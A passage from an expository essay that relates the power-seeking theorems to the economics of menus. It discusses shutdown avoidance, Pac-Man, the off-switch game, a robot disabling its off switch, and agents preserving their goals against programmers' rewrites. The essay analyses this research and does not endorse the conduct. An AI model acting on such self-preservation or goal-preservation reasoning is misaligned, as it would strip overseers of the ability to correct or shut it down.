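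This happens in the eight-state environment itself. An agent that enters the terminal state is in its final position after one step, but an agent that goes left has to pass through the hall first. So no plan on the left is a relabelled copy of going straight to a state and staying there. Thorstad, in restating the theorem, wrongly concludes that going left is optimal over entering the terminal state for most reward functions at any discount rate. Suppose one state has a reward of 0 and all the others have 1, which gives an orbit of eight reward functions. If the 0 is in the left hall or in L1, entering the terminal state is optimal and going left is not. The reverse is true only if the 0 is in the terminal state. Entering the terminal state therefore beats going left by two reward functions to one at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

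### Three results for average reward

The remaining results avoid the problem with the hall by considering agents that maximise average reward per step over an infinite future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A reward that such an agent collects only a finite number of times doesn't affect the average.

Now only the agent's long-run share of time in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call each set of shares a recurrent state distribution, and we can call it a long-run pattern. The agent can reach six of these patterns from the start. It can end up permanently in the terminal state, L1, R1 or R2, or it can divide its time equally between the two left rooms or between the two right rooms. Dividing it between R1 and R2 is never strictly best, so the other five patterns are the non-dominated ones.

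Proposition 6.12 is the counterpart of the result comparing the POWER of two states. If the long-run patterns available from s include a relabelled copy of the non-dominated ones from s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ at γ = 1 for most bounded distributions. If s also has a non-dominated pattern outside this copy, the reverse comparison does not hold. For example, R1 has more POWER than the terminal state in this sense. Swapping the two states gives the required copy, and an agent at R1 can also settle in R2, which is outside the copy.

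Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up. Take two sets of long-run patterns, D and D′, that are both available from s. The theorem has two conditions:

- D contains a relabelled copy of D′.
- No pattern in D or D′ shares a state with any non-dominated pattern that is outside both sets.

Then, for most distributions, a pattern in D is at least as likely to be optimal as one in D′. The reverse is false if D contains a non-dominated pattern outside the copy. In the example, D could be the three patterns on the right and D′ the two on the left. The only other pattern, staying in the terminal state, shares no states with these. As before, with optimality, this second condition ensures that the swap does not change the value of the remaining alternatives.

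Corollary 6.14 is much easier to apply. It requires only that the agent, starting from s, can guarantee that it ends up permanently in whichever of two states it chooses. For most distributions, staying in a given one of these states is then no more likely to be optimal than the other long-run patterns, taken together, are to include an optimal one. This is because if the given state is better than every other pattern, swapping its reward with the second state's makes the second state better, so the first is no longer optimal. The reverse of the corollary's comparison is false if there is a third state where the agent can settle.

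Turner and Tadepalli later proved that having more such swaps makes the majority larger, which Turner and colleagues had left open. In the eight-state environment, the terminal state can swap with L1, R1 or R2, so each reward function that favours it has three different partners that don't. Avoiding the terminal state therefore maximises average reward for at least three quarters of every orbit. With independent uniform rewards, the share is about 76 per cent.

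The average-reward results don't exactly fit any agent with a discount rate below 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so if one action seeks strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1, it also does so at rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding question about optimality to future work. The orbit with a single 0 shows why the result doesn't automatically carry over to optimality. For average reward, a 0 in the left hall doesn't matter, so left and the terminal state draw one to one. At a discount rate of 0.999, the terminal state still wins two to one because a 0 in the hall counts against left.

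### Shutdown and Pac-Man

The corollary applies to any state in which the agent can settle, including attractive ones. For example, a robot in a room could stand idle at the exact centre for ever. For most reward functions, ending up somewhere else is at least as good, but the robot may still cross the centre on the way.

An agent can't pass through a terminal state, so a policy that ends up anywhere else has to avoid that state altogether. Turner and colleagues conclude that when a terminal state represents shutdown and other lasting options exist, policies that maximise average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

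Turner and Tadepalli apply this to the full game of Pac-Man, which has far more endings than the version with a cherry and an apple. They keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so that any state can have any reward. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. Going left still means immediate death, which rules out thousands of long-run patterns that the player could reach by going elsewhere. For most reward functions, therefore, going left does not maximise average reward. They suggest that as few as one in a million reward functions might favour immediate death.

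This result concerns immediate death and doesn't imply that the player tries to survive for ever. Each later "game over" screen, with the player and the ghosts in different positions, is another terminal state with its own reward. Many reward functions give their highest reward to one of these screens, and the best policy is then to stay alive until the player can die in the right place. Turner and Tadepalli describe the earlier result as avoiding immediate death in order to reach a later terminal state. Applied to an AI system, the corollary supports the claim that the system would tend to avoid being shut down now, when shutdown would rule out other endings, but it might still switch itself off later.

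Turner and colleagues outline how the theorems could apply to other tasks. A robot that breaks a vase loses options, so Proposition 6.9 suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately. In a building with three similar rooms, the long-run patterns fall into three matching sets, the kind of regularity Theorem 6.13 requires. The theorem doesn't determine which route an agent takes to its final pattern, so it is most useful at a fork where each action leads to a separate set of patterns. If one set contains a relabelled copy of the other, the action that leads to the first set tends to be optimal for average reward and to seek POWER.

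### The conjecture about resources

In their discussion, Turner and colleagues imagine a real-world agent that maximises average reward and starts to misbehave. They write that such agents would generally prevent people from deactivating them if this were physically possible. They then conjecture that when the discount rate is close to 1, optimal policies will seek power by accumulating resources, at the expense of any other agents in the environment.

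The claim about deactivation is fairly close to Corollary 6.14. The corollary applies if we represent deactivation as a single terminal state and the agent can prevent it and then settle in at least one other state. It covers only optimal policies for average reward in a finite environment whose state the agent can fully observe. Thorstad also questions whether a single state is the right way to represent deactivation.

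Turner and colleagues do not prove the conjecture about resources, which goes well beyond the theorems. The theorems compare sets of states and paths, and contain no quantity such as money or energy that an agent could hoard. To apply them to money, we would have to show that a rich agent's options include a relabelled copy of a poor agent's. Getting rich also takes time, and a one-step delay was enough to break the match between the left side and the terminal state. The results for average reward ignore such delays, but they hold only at γ = 1, whereas the conjecture is about discount rates close to 1.

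The theorems also don't cover harm to other agents. A Markov decision process can represent people only as part of the environment, through the probabilities of moving from one state to another. POWER measures what one agent can achieve, and its definition doesn't make one agent's gain another's loss. According to the paper's discussion section, there is no formal account yet of whether, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

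Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. They also accept that counting relabelled reward functions is most relevant when we know nothing about the agent's goal, whereas developers usually try to specify a good one. They still worry that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking, but such a count cannot show how often developers trying to find one will fail.

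## POWER as the value of a menu

Kreps's formula and the definition of POWER both add up the value of the best available option for each of a range of possible goals. The main difference is that Kreps's person chooses from a list of items, while the agent in POWER chooses a policy. A subtraction and a change of scale turn each policy into a lottery, which makes POWER a case of Kreps's formula.

### From policies to lotteries

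A visit distribution starts with one full visit to the agent's current state. Turner and colleagues prove that its entries are never negative and always add up to 1/(1 − γ). If we subtract the initial visit, the total falls to γ/(1 − γ), and no entry becomes negative because later visits only add to the distribution. Multiplying every entry by (1 − γ)/γ then makes the total 1, so the entries are probabilities and the policy has become a lottery over future states.

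We can picture this lottery as a game that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step the agent takes. The lottery gives the probability that the game ends in each state, and its expected reward is the policy's value after the same subtraction and change of scale.

In the eight-state environment from the previous section, a discount rate of 0.5 gives the following lotteries.

| Policy | Discounted visits | Lottery |
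|---|---|---|
| From L1, stay | 2 to L1 | L1 for certain |
| From L1, alternate | 1.33 to L1, 0.67 to L2 | L1 with probability 1/3, L2 with 2/3 |
| From R1, stay | 2 to R1 | R1 for certain |
| From R1, alternate | 1.33 to R1, 0.67 to R2 | R1 with probability 1/3, R2 with 2/3 |
| From R1, move to R2 and stay | 1 to R1, 1 to R2 | R2 for certain |

From R1, the agent can have either room for certain, so a lottery between them adds nothing to the value of the menu. This indifference to randomising, which Dekel and colleagues assume, explains why the power-seeking theorems can ignore dominated visit distributions. At L1, the agent cannot have L2 for certain, so the matching lottery raises the value of the menu from 0.5 to 0.61 when rewards are independent and uniform.

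### POWER in Kreps's formula

Let M be the set of lotteries available from a state, and suppose that there are finitely many possible reward functions R₁ to Rₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Write best(M, R) for the highest expected reward that any lottery in M has under R. Then

POWER = p₁ × best(M, R₁) + … + pₙ × best(M, Rₙ).

Kreps's formula has no separate probabilities, but we get his version by multiplying every reward in R₁ by p₁, every reward in R₂ by p₂, and so on. For a continuous range of reward functions, the sum becomes an integral, as it can in the additive formula of Dekel and colleagues.

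| Economics of menus | Power-seeking theorems |
|---|---|
| Prize | State |
| Lottery over prizes | A policy's visit distribution, without the current visit and rescaled |
| Menu | All the lotteries available from a state |
| Taste | Reward function |
| Probability of each taste | Distribution over reward functions |
| Value of a menu | POWER of a state |
| Probability of choosing an item | Optimality probability |
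| Item that only randomises among others | Dominated visit distribution |
| No counterpart in Kreps's theory | Relabelled copy, orbit |

The translation also works in the other direction. Given any finite menu of lotteries, we can build a state with one action for each lottery. Each action uses its lottery's probabilities to move the agent at random to a state where it stays forever.

The discount rate has no separate row because the lotteries already include it. When the agent alternates from L1, the probability of L2 is 1/(1 + γ), which is 0.91 for a discount rate of 0.1 and 0.53 for a rate of 0.9. The impatient agent can get L2 almost for certain because it hardly cares that it must leave after one step. Its POWER at L1 is therefore higher than the patient agent's, although both face the same rooms and doors. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates time preference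 with two flatmates who make a deal. One picks today's ice cream shop and gains short-term POWER, while the other picks where they will live next year and gains long-term POWER.

### Checking the axioms

POWER satisfies both of Kreps's axioms for any fixed distribution over bounded reward functions, for the same reason that his own formula does. A larger menu is never worse, and an option that adds no value to a menu also adds none to a larger menu containing it. If there are infinitely many reward functions, such an option may still help under some of them, but these have total probability zero, so they don't affect the average for either menu.

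The distribution of goals has to be the same for every menu. If agents with larger menus tended to have goals that were harder to satisfy, a larger menu could have a lower average value.

POWER also satisfies the full independence axiom of Dekel and colleagues, under which a coin toss between two menus is worth the average of their values. Turner and colleagues use the same averaging in their definition of power-seeking, which scores an action by the average POWER of the states it may lead to.

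But Kreps's axioms do not imply the power-seeking theorems. The flexibility axiom compares a menu with its own subsets, and the lotteries at L1 are not a subset of those at R1, because they involve different rooms. If L1 and L2 are likely to have high rewards and R1 and R2 low ones, L1 has more POWER than R1. The theorems compare the two menus by swapping the rooms' rewards, so they show only that R1 has at least as much POWER as L1 for most distributions. When one state's lotteries include all of another's without relabelling, the first state has at least as much POWER for every distribution.

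### How much a menu is worth and how often it is best

Ahn and Sarver work with two quantities that match POWER and optimality probability. The first is the value of a menu, which is the utility of its best item averaged over tastes. The second is the probability of choosing an item, which is the total probability of the tastes for which that item is best, apart from ties. Optimality probability is this second quantity for an agent choosing among policies. The optimality probability of going right is the probability that at least one of the best lotteries available from the start involves going right.

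Choice probabilities in Ahn and Sarver's model can differ from optimality probabilities only when there are ties. Their person breaks a tie and chooses one item, whereas optimality probability counts every action that ties for best. With independent uniform rewards, two different lotteries tie with probability zero, so the two probabilities are equal.

Multiplying every reward in one reward function by ten changes POWER but doesn't change any optimality probability. The same policies remain optimal for that reward function, but it now counts ten times as much in the average that defines POWER. Ahn and Sarver point out that we therefore cannot tell from choice probabilities alone whether a person gains or loses when one sometimes-chosen item replaces another.

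In Section 1, an entry fee made the average and the majority disagree. They can also disagree without a fee. Suppose rewards of 10, 1 and 0 are assigned at random to three states a, b and c, one to each. Menu A offers a choice between a for certain and an even lottery over all three states, which is always worth 11/3, or about 3.67. Menu B offers only a coin flip between b and c.

| Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Best in A | Best in B | Better menu |
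|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | A |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.67 | 5 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 3.67 | 5 | B |
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 3.67 | 5.5 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 3.67 | 5.5 | B |

A is worth 5.78 on average and B only 3.67, yet B is better in four of the six orders. A has the higher average because it leads by 9.5 in the other two orders, while B's lead is never more than 1.83. Turner and colleagues loosely describe this as a contrast between the mean and the median. Here A's mean advantage over B is 2.11, but its median advantage is negative.

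B has the lowest POWER that any menu can have with these rewards. Under an exchangeable distribution, no state is expected to be better than another, so every lottery has the same average. A menu with only one lottery, like B, has that average as its POWER, and no menu can have less. So under two thirds of the goals, the agent prefers the menu that leaves it no choice.

A's higher average comes entirely from the three-way lottery. Without it, A would hold only "a for certain" and would also be worth 3.67. The lottery is valuable only to an agent confined to A. An agent that knows its goal and can enter either menu never uses the lottery, because it takes a if a has the reward of 10 and otherwise does better with the coin flip in B. The three-way lottery is a random choice between those two options, with a one-third chance of taking a and a two-thirds chance of tossing the coin.

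The example does not contradict the power-seeking theorems. They would apply in A's favour only if A contained a relabelled copy of B, which would be a coin flip between two states, and A has no such lottery. B does not contain a copy of A either. The theorems' majorities must also hold in every orbit, and the majority in this example does not. With rewards of 10, 9 and 0 instead, B is better in only two of the six orders, those in which a has the reward of 0, because a reward of 9 now beats both the three-way lottery and the coin flip.

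Changing the scale can also reverse the averages. If we take the earlier rewards of 10, 1 and 0 and multiply them all by ten in the four orders where B is better, A is worth 27.78 on average and B 35.17. No agent changes its choice, and B is still better in four orders out of six. However, the new distribution is not exchangeable, because the rewards are scaled up whenever a does not get the top reward.

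### Why optimality probability is not a menu value

The value of a menu depends on what is in it and on the distribution over tastes. Optimality probability also depends on what else is available. Suppose we add "b for certain" to A. This lottery is worth 10 in two of the orders where B used to be better, so B is now better in only two orders out of six. B's average is still 3.67 because its contents haven't changed.

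In general, menus cannot be scored so that, of any two, the one with the higher score is better for most goals. There is a counterexample with three menus, each containing one lottery.

| Menu | Probability of a | Probability of b | Probability of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Y | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Z | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

With rewards of 10, 1 and 0, the better of two menus gives the state worth 10 a higher probability, because the reward of 1 is too small to make up the difference. Y gives b and c a higher probability than X does, so Y beats X in the four of six orders where b or c is worth 10. For the same reason, Z beats Y and X beats Z. No score can match all three comparisons, because it would have to rise from X to Y, from Y to Z, and from Z back to X. The distribution is exchangeable and all three menus have the same POWER, so the cycle does not come from favouring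 any state in advance.

### The correction by Shah and Kosoy

Turner had to address the difference between the two quantities soon after he first published his results. He had interpreted one of the early theorems as showing that agents tend to seek states with more power. Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem with this interpretation. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (2019), published under his forum name, TurnTrout, he accepted the objection and softened the claim. He knew of no errors in the proofs.

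The theorem concerned how much each course of action contributes to a state's POWER. In a comment on the post, Shah explained that this contribution depends both on how often the course of action is best and on how much reward it brings when it is. In menu A, the item that is best less often contributes more. The item "a for certain" is best in only two of the six orders, but it is worth 10 in those, so it contributes 3.33 to the average. The three-way lottery is best in the other four but contributes only 2.44.

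According to Shah, the theorem showed that if one set of paths contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. This link between the two quantities is loose and hard to use for prediction. As TurnTrout conceded, we learn nothing from relating a path's POWER contribution to its optimality probability unless we already know that probability.

Shah also suggested a story to illustrate the problem. A school leaver can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. Trade school has more POWER because its graduates can still go to college afterwards, so all three careers remain open to them. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best two thirds of the time, because trade school would only delay the two careers that require college.

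This example shows how little reward an agent has to give up to take the detour. Suppose the careers are worth 3, 2 and 1 per step in random order, school is worth nothing, and the discount rate is 0.99. We can again value each route by its lotteries.

| Best career | Orders | College first | Trade school first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two college careers | 4 of 6 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| The trade career | 2 of 6 | 1.98 | 2.97 |
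| Average | | 2.64 | 2.95 |

In four orders, going to trade school first delays the best career by a step and loses 0.03. In the other two, it gains 0.99. Trade school is the better choice on average, but most agents that know their goal should skip it.

Turner and colleagues include a formal version in an appendix to the 2021 paper. With uniform rewards and a discount rate approaching 1, one action from the starting state leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. Every long-run pattern available from the second state is also available from the first, without relabelling. So at γ = 1, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second under every reward distribution, as the flexibility axiom requires, but avoiding it is still optimal for most reward functions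 drawn from the uniform distribution.

The results on optimal actions allow for this. Proposition 6.9 requires a copy that reaches matching states at matching times, but someone who starts with trade school reaches the college careers a step late. Theorem 6.13 does not specify the agent's route. The conflict disappears at the forks described in the previous section, where the two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

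TurnTrout concluded that the example "kills any hope" of proving that agents simply go to the states with the most power. Some powerful states are too far out of the way to be worth visiting, depending on where the agent starts.

An agent with a large menu will usually give it up. Suppose an agent is at a junction where it can stay or move to any of six final states, and the rewards of all seven states are independent and uniform. For a very patient agent, the junction has a POWER of about 7/8 and each final state has a POWER of 1/2. A policy that maximised POWER at every step would therefore stay at the junction for ever. But staying is the best long-run option for only one in seven reward functions, and for the rest, moving to a final state is better. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares this to money, which consumers acquire in order to spend.

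## Whose uncertainty it is

The power-seeking theorems and Kreps's theory use the same averages, but in the theorems only an observer is unsure of the goal. The agent at the junction already knows which state it wants, so it loses nothing by giving up the other six of its seven options, whereas a person in Kreps's theory would lose something because they might later want one of those six.

### An agent that knows its goal

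A fixed-goal agent knows its reward function and expects it never to change. Any such agent satisfies Kreps's condition (1.2), because combining two menus adds no lottery that wasn't already in one of them. A strict preference for flexibility would require the agent to rank the union of two menus above both of them, which it never does. It prefers a larger menu to a smaller one only if the larger menu contains something better than anything in the smaller one.

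We can see the difference by valuing three menus made from prizes worth 3, 2 and 1. Each of the first three rows covers two of the six possible orders.

| Who values the menu | {a} | {b, c} | {a, b, c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents for whom a is worth 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Agents for whom a is worth 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Agents for whom a is worth 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average over all six agents | 2 | 2.67 | 3 |

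For every agent, the full menu is worth the same as the better of the two smaller ones. It is worth more than both only when its value is averaged across agents. Two of the six agents would pay up to 1 to add prize a to {b, c}, and the other four would pay nothing. The average is 0.33, but that is not the most any one agent would pay.

Someone choosing a menu for an unknown agent could still use the average. A hotel manager who orders food before the guests arrive has good reason to want variety, even if each guest only ever eats one dish. But the manager must decide how to compare one guest's pleasure with another's, because the average depends on the scale of each reward function.

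These menus consist of complete plans, and a plan can include an instruction such as "take the umbrella if it rains". An agent with a fixed goal may therefore keep an umbrella it might not need, because its best plan uses the umbrella in some weather, not because it might turn out to have a different goal.

Turner and colleagues put themselves in the manager's position when they introduce optimality probability. They imagine someone who will deploy a system in a known environment without knowing the exact form of its rewards, or who is thinking about future agents whose details nobody knows yet. The theorems also cover a single known reward function, but they then hold for most relabelled versions of that function, which doesn't help us predict what the agent will do.

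### Relabelled goals and real agents

Thorstad calls such facts about relabelled goals "motivationally inert". His example is the agent from the eight-state environment whose highest reward, 3, is in the terminal state, so it should shut itself down. Only 321 of the 1,680 reward functions in its orbit, or 19 per cent, make the terminal state the single best place to end up by average reward. But the agent maximises its own values, and the other reward functions in the orbit don't influence it.

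Thorstad therefore looks for a reading on which the count would matter. He thinks the most natural one is that the agent was lucky. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the other arrangements of its values, and most of those favour avoiding shutdown. Developers who train many such agents should then expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad replies with an analogy. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have had the swapped values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list, at −150 and −500, raises the share of arrangements that favour a crime from half to 18 of 24, but it hardly makes him more likely to become a criminal. He expects a superintelligent agent with a reasonable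 capacity for moral learning to be similar. The theorems do not model learning or training, so we can't use them to work out which rearrangements could easily have come about.

Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and they count designers' efforts to specify a good reward function as such information.

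Suppose that developers' efforts make each of the 321 functions that favour shutdown ten times as likely as each of the others. The probability that the agent favours shutdown then rises from 19 to 70 per cent. The odds can be much longer in bigger environments. If only one reward function in a million favours the outcome that developers want, they have to make each such function about a million times as likely as each of the others to get even odds. Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to narrow a million functions down to one, if each answer rules out half of those that remain.

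So Thorstad is right that the count is not a forecast, either for an agent whose goal we know or for agents that people have trained. It measures how precisely developers must specify a goal to avoid power-seeking. It would also be a fair guide to what happens when they fail, if failed training scattered rewards among states at random. One of Thorstad's examples suggests that it doesn't. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was close to the intended one, and we would have to study such near misses to know whether they favour keeping options open.

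*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) raises a related difficulty for the informal argument that agents will protect themselves. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals taken together. The theorems avoid this difficulty because a reward function represents everything the agent cares about, with each concern already weighed against the others. But "most reward functions" then means most complete sets of values, so predicting an agent's behavior requires assuming how likely each set is.

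### An agent that is unsure of its goal

Some AI researchers have proposed building agents that are uncertain about their own goals, which puts the agents in the position of Kreps's person. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what the human values. The robot is considering an act and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. Or it can announce the act and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

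Suppose the act is worth either 10 or −8 to the human, with equal probability, and the human knows which.

| Robot's move | If the act is worth 10 | If the act is worth −8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −8 | 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Acting at once is the menu {act}, switching off is {off}, and waiting is {act, off}. The combined menu is worth 5, more than either menu alone, so the robot has a preference for flexibility. The only difference from Kreps's diner is that the robot chooses the menu and the human picks from it.

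This preference makes the robot keep its off switch. In the power-seeking theorems, shutdown is a state with few options, and most reward functions favour avoiding it. Shutdown also leaves the robot with no further options in the off-switch game, but the possibility of shutdown is an item on the robot's menu, and disabling the switch would remove it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always makes the right choice, waiting is never worse than the robot's other moves. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. The result holds even for a very confident robot. If the act has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −8, acting at once is worth 9.82 on average, and waiting is worth 9.90.

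Uncertainty alone does not produce this effect. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an agent in a Markov decision process that can never learn more about its reward function behaves as if it had the average reward function. A robot with nobody to consult would treat the act as worth 1 and go ahead. For the same reason, the menu {b, c} in the first section was worth no more than {a} to someone who had to choose between b and c without knowing their values.

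### When the human makes mistakes

The robot has less reason to wait if the human sometimes makes the wrong choice. Suppose this happens with probability e, whatever the act is worth. Waiting is then worth 5 − 9e, because the human may block an act worth 10 or allow one worth −8. This is better than acting at once as long as the human is wrong less than about 44 per cent of the time. The robot that is 99 per cent confident should bypass any human who is wrong more than about 0.8 per cent of the time.

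A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to tolerate the human's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to the human is optimal for such a robot only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by it. Their example of a machine that should not defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is certain of what it should do, and the toddler would have little idea when to press an off switch.

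Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, the paper also considers a human whose chance of allowing the act rises smoothly with the act's value. The robot's belief about that value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best move is then

Δ = σ² × (average responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability of a correction).

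Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow the act when the act's value rises slightly. A correction is a human decision that overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if corrections came at random. The robot should wait if its uncertainty and the human's responsiveness are high enough to make the first term larger than the second.

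Too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a robot that gets a noisy report of a customer's preferences. The robot produces the most value when it is exactly as uncertain as the evidence warrants. Any more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait but reduces that value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance between a robot that resists correction by an irrational human and one that is too inefficient to be worth having.

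Another limitation, which matters more for the comparison with Kreps, is that the robot in this game can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to act. If the source is perfectly reliable, this plan is worth 5 in the example, the same as waiting for a human who never errs and more than waiting for one who does. The robot still has both items on its menu, since it can switch itself off, but people can no longer correct it. A preference for flexibility therefore protects the off switch only if the robot has no better way to find out what the human wants.

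### Tastes that will change

The robot that waits treats the human's decision as information about what it should have been doing. Similarly, if Kreps's diner finds on the night that they want chicken, then chicken is the right dish, and they are glad to have kept it on the menu.

People can also foresee unwelcome changes in their tastes, a problem the economist Robert Strotz studied in the 1950s. For example, a diner on a diet may want chicken but know that they will choose steak if it is available. By their present taste, chicken is worth 1 and steak 0. The menu {chicken} is therefore worth 1, but {chicken, steak} is worth 0, because they would pick the steak. The diner prefers the smaller menu, which violates Kreps's flexibility axiom, and may want to commit in advance. The standard example of such commitment is Ulysses, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast before they reach the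 Sirens.

In Kreps's formula, a person's taste at the time of the later choice determines both which item they pick and how much it is worth. The dieting diner will also pick according to tomorrow's taste, but judges the item's worth by today's.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that foresees a change to its reward function. Suppose an agent values prizes a, b and c at 3, 2 and 1, and its programmers are about to rewrite its reward function so that it ranks c first. If it judges the future by its present values, the menu {a, b, c} is worth only 1, because it will later pick c. The menu {b} is worth 2, so the agent would prefer to give up a and c. It would do even better to stop the programmers and get a, which is worth 3.

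This is the standard argument for goal preservation, one of the instrumental values on Bostrom's list. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* says that an agent fixated on maximising its utility function will never choose an action it predicts will alter that function. "Never" is too strong, since some alterations don't change what the agent does. If the programmers swapped the values of b and c, the agent would still pick a and would have no reason to object. The general tendency still seems sound. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires even among agents whose desires are random.

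The argument assumes that the agent treats its present reward function as final. A robot like the one in the off-switch game could see the rewriting as evidence that humans value c most, and so have a reason to allow it. An agent that is certain of its goal may therefore resist being switched off or having its goal changed, while one that is unsure may accept both from people it trusts to know better.

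### Must a rational agent keep its goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

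For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. Nobody offers her any on Monday, and that night she abandons the goal. On Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

The obvious objection is that Ronya was irrational on Monday. In the discussion under Southan's LessWrong post about the paper, one commenter gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest after the first unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. On the first day she still wants a blue wall, and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one, so she is irrational that day if she doesn't press it, whatever she wants the next day.

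The paper anticipates this reply. It argues that means-rationality normally forbids people to deprive themselves of means they will need, except when the missing means is the goal itself. On this view, Marian can rationally set herself up to fail at a goal she will no longer have when the failure comes. The commenter answers that irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, rather than in the failure that follows.

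Some philosophers hold the wide-scope view, that rationality requires only that a person's ends, means and beliefs fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to restore the fit when someone does not intend the means to their end: intend the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. If dropping the end is always acceptable, Ronya and Marian have done nothing wrong. A common objection is that these three responses do not seem equally rational.

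Southan concludes only that abandoning a goal is not irrational. In the discussion, Southan grants that keeping a goal is usually rational and normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it. The conclusion is not a prediction about what AI systems will do, and Southan accepts that there may be other reasons to expect them to keep their goals.

Much of the disagreement depends on what we mean by a goal. Southan and colleagues mean an end that the agent intends to bring about. Several commenters mean something closer to a reward function, and one of them describes two ways an agent could use it to add up future rewards. An agent that judges every future state by its present reward function has a reason to keep that function. But if it judges each state by the reward function it will have at the time, it should switch at once to a goal that is very easy to satisfy. For instance, if it can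 get only prize c, it would make itself value c most.

The fixed-goal agent in the power-seeking theorems judges every future state by one reward function. If such an agent foresees a change of goal and still judges the future by its original reward function, it counts the resulting loss before the change happens, and the timing problem gives it no reason to ignore that loss. But Southan and his co-authors show that an agent can be rational about means without judging the future this way, so anyone who predicts that AI systems will protect their goals has to argue separately that those systems will judge the future by their current goals.

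## What counts as having more options

If an agent's goal stays fixed, adding options to its menu never makes the menu worse, whatever the goal is, so we don't need to average over goals. But few real choices are between a menu and a larger one that contains it. Someone who moves to Paris gives up living in Rome, and neither city's menu contains the other's. For such cases, the power-seeking theorems check whether one menu contains a copy of the other with the outcomes relabelled. A menu that is larger in this sense can still be worse for some goals, so the theorems need either a probability distribution over goals that relabelling doesn't change (an exchangeable distribution) or a count of the goals that favor each menu among all relabelled versions of a goal (its orbit).

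### Four ways to be larger

Tarsney defines four relations between the branches of a decision tree and asks what each one lets us predict about an agent whose goals we don't know. He draws the agent's utility function from a symmetric distribution, which favours no outcome in advance. The distribution doesn't have to be uniform, but it must give some probability to every range of utility functions and almost never produce an agent indifferent between all outcomes. If two branches tie, the agent picks one at random.

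| Relation | What the larger menu contains | How often the agent takes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the smaller menu, and others | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the smaller menu, with room to move from each in any direction | With probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | A relabelled copy of the smaller menu, and other lotteries | At least half the time |
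| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of the smaller menu, with room to move in any direction | More than half the time |

If a larger menu contains every lottery in a smaller one, it is at least as good for any agent, because the agent can still choose its favourite from the smaller menu. For each extra lottery, some utility function ranks it above everything in the smaller menu, and so do all the utility functions close to that one. The larger menu is strictly better for an agent with any of these utility functions, which together have positive probability.

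For interiority, we can again draw the lotteries over three outcomes as points in a triangle. The smaller menu is a region strictly inside the larger one. An agent can take its favorite lottery in the smaller region and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving the larger region. So every agent that prefers some outcomes to others does strictly better with the larger menu, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

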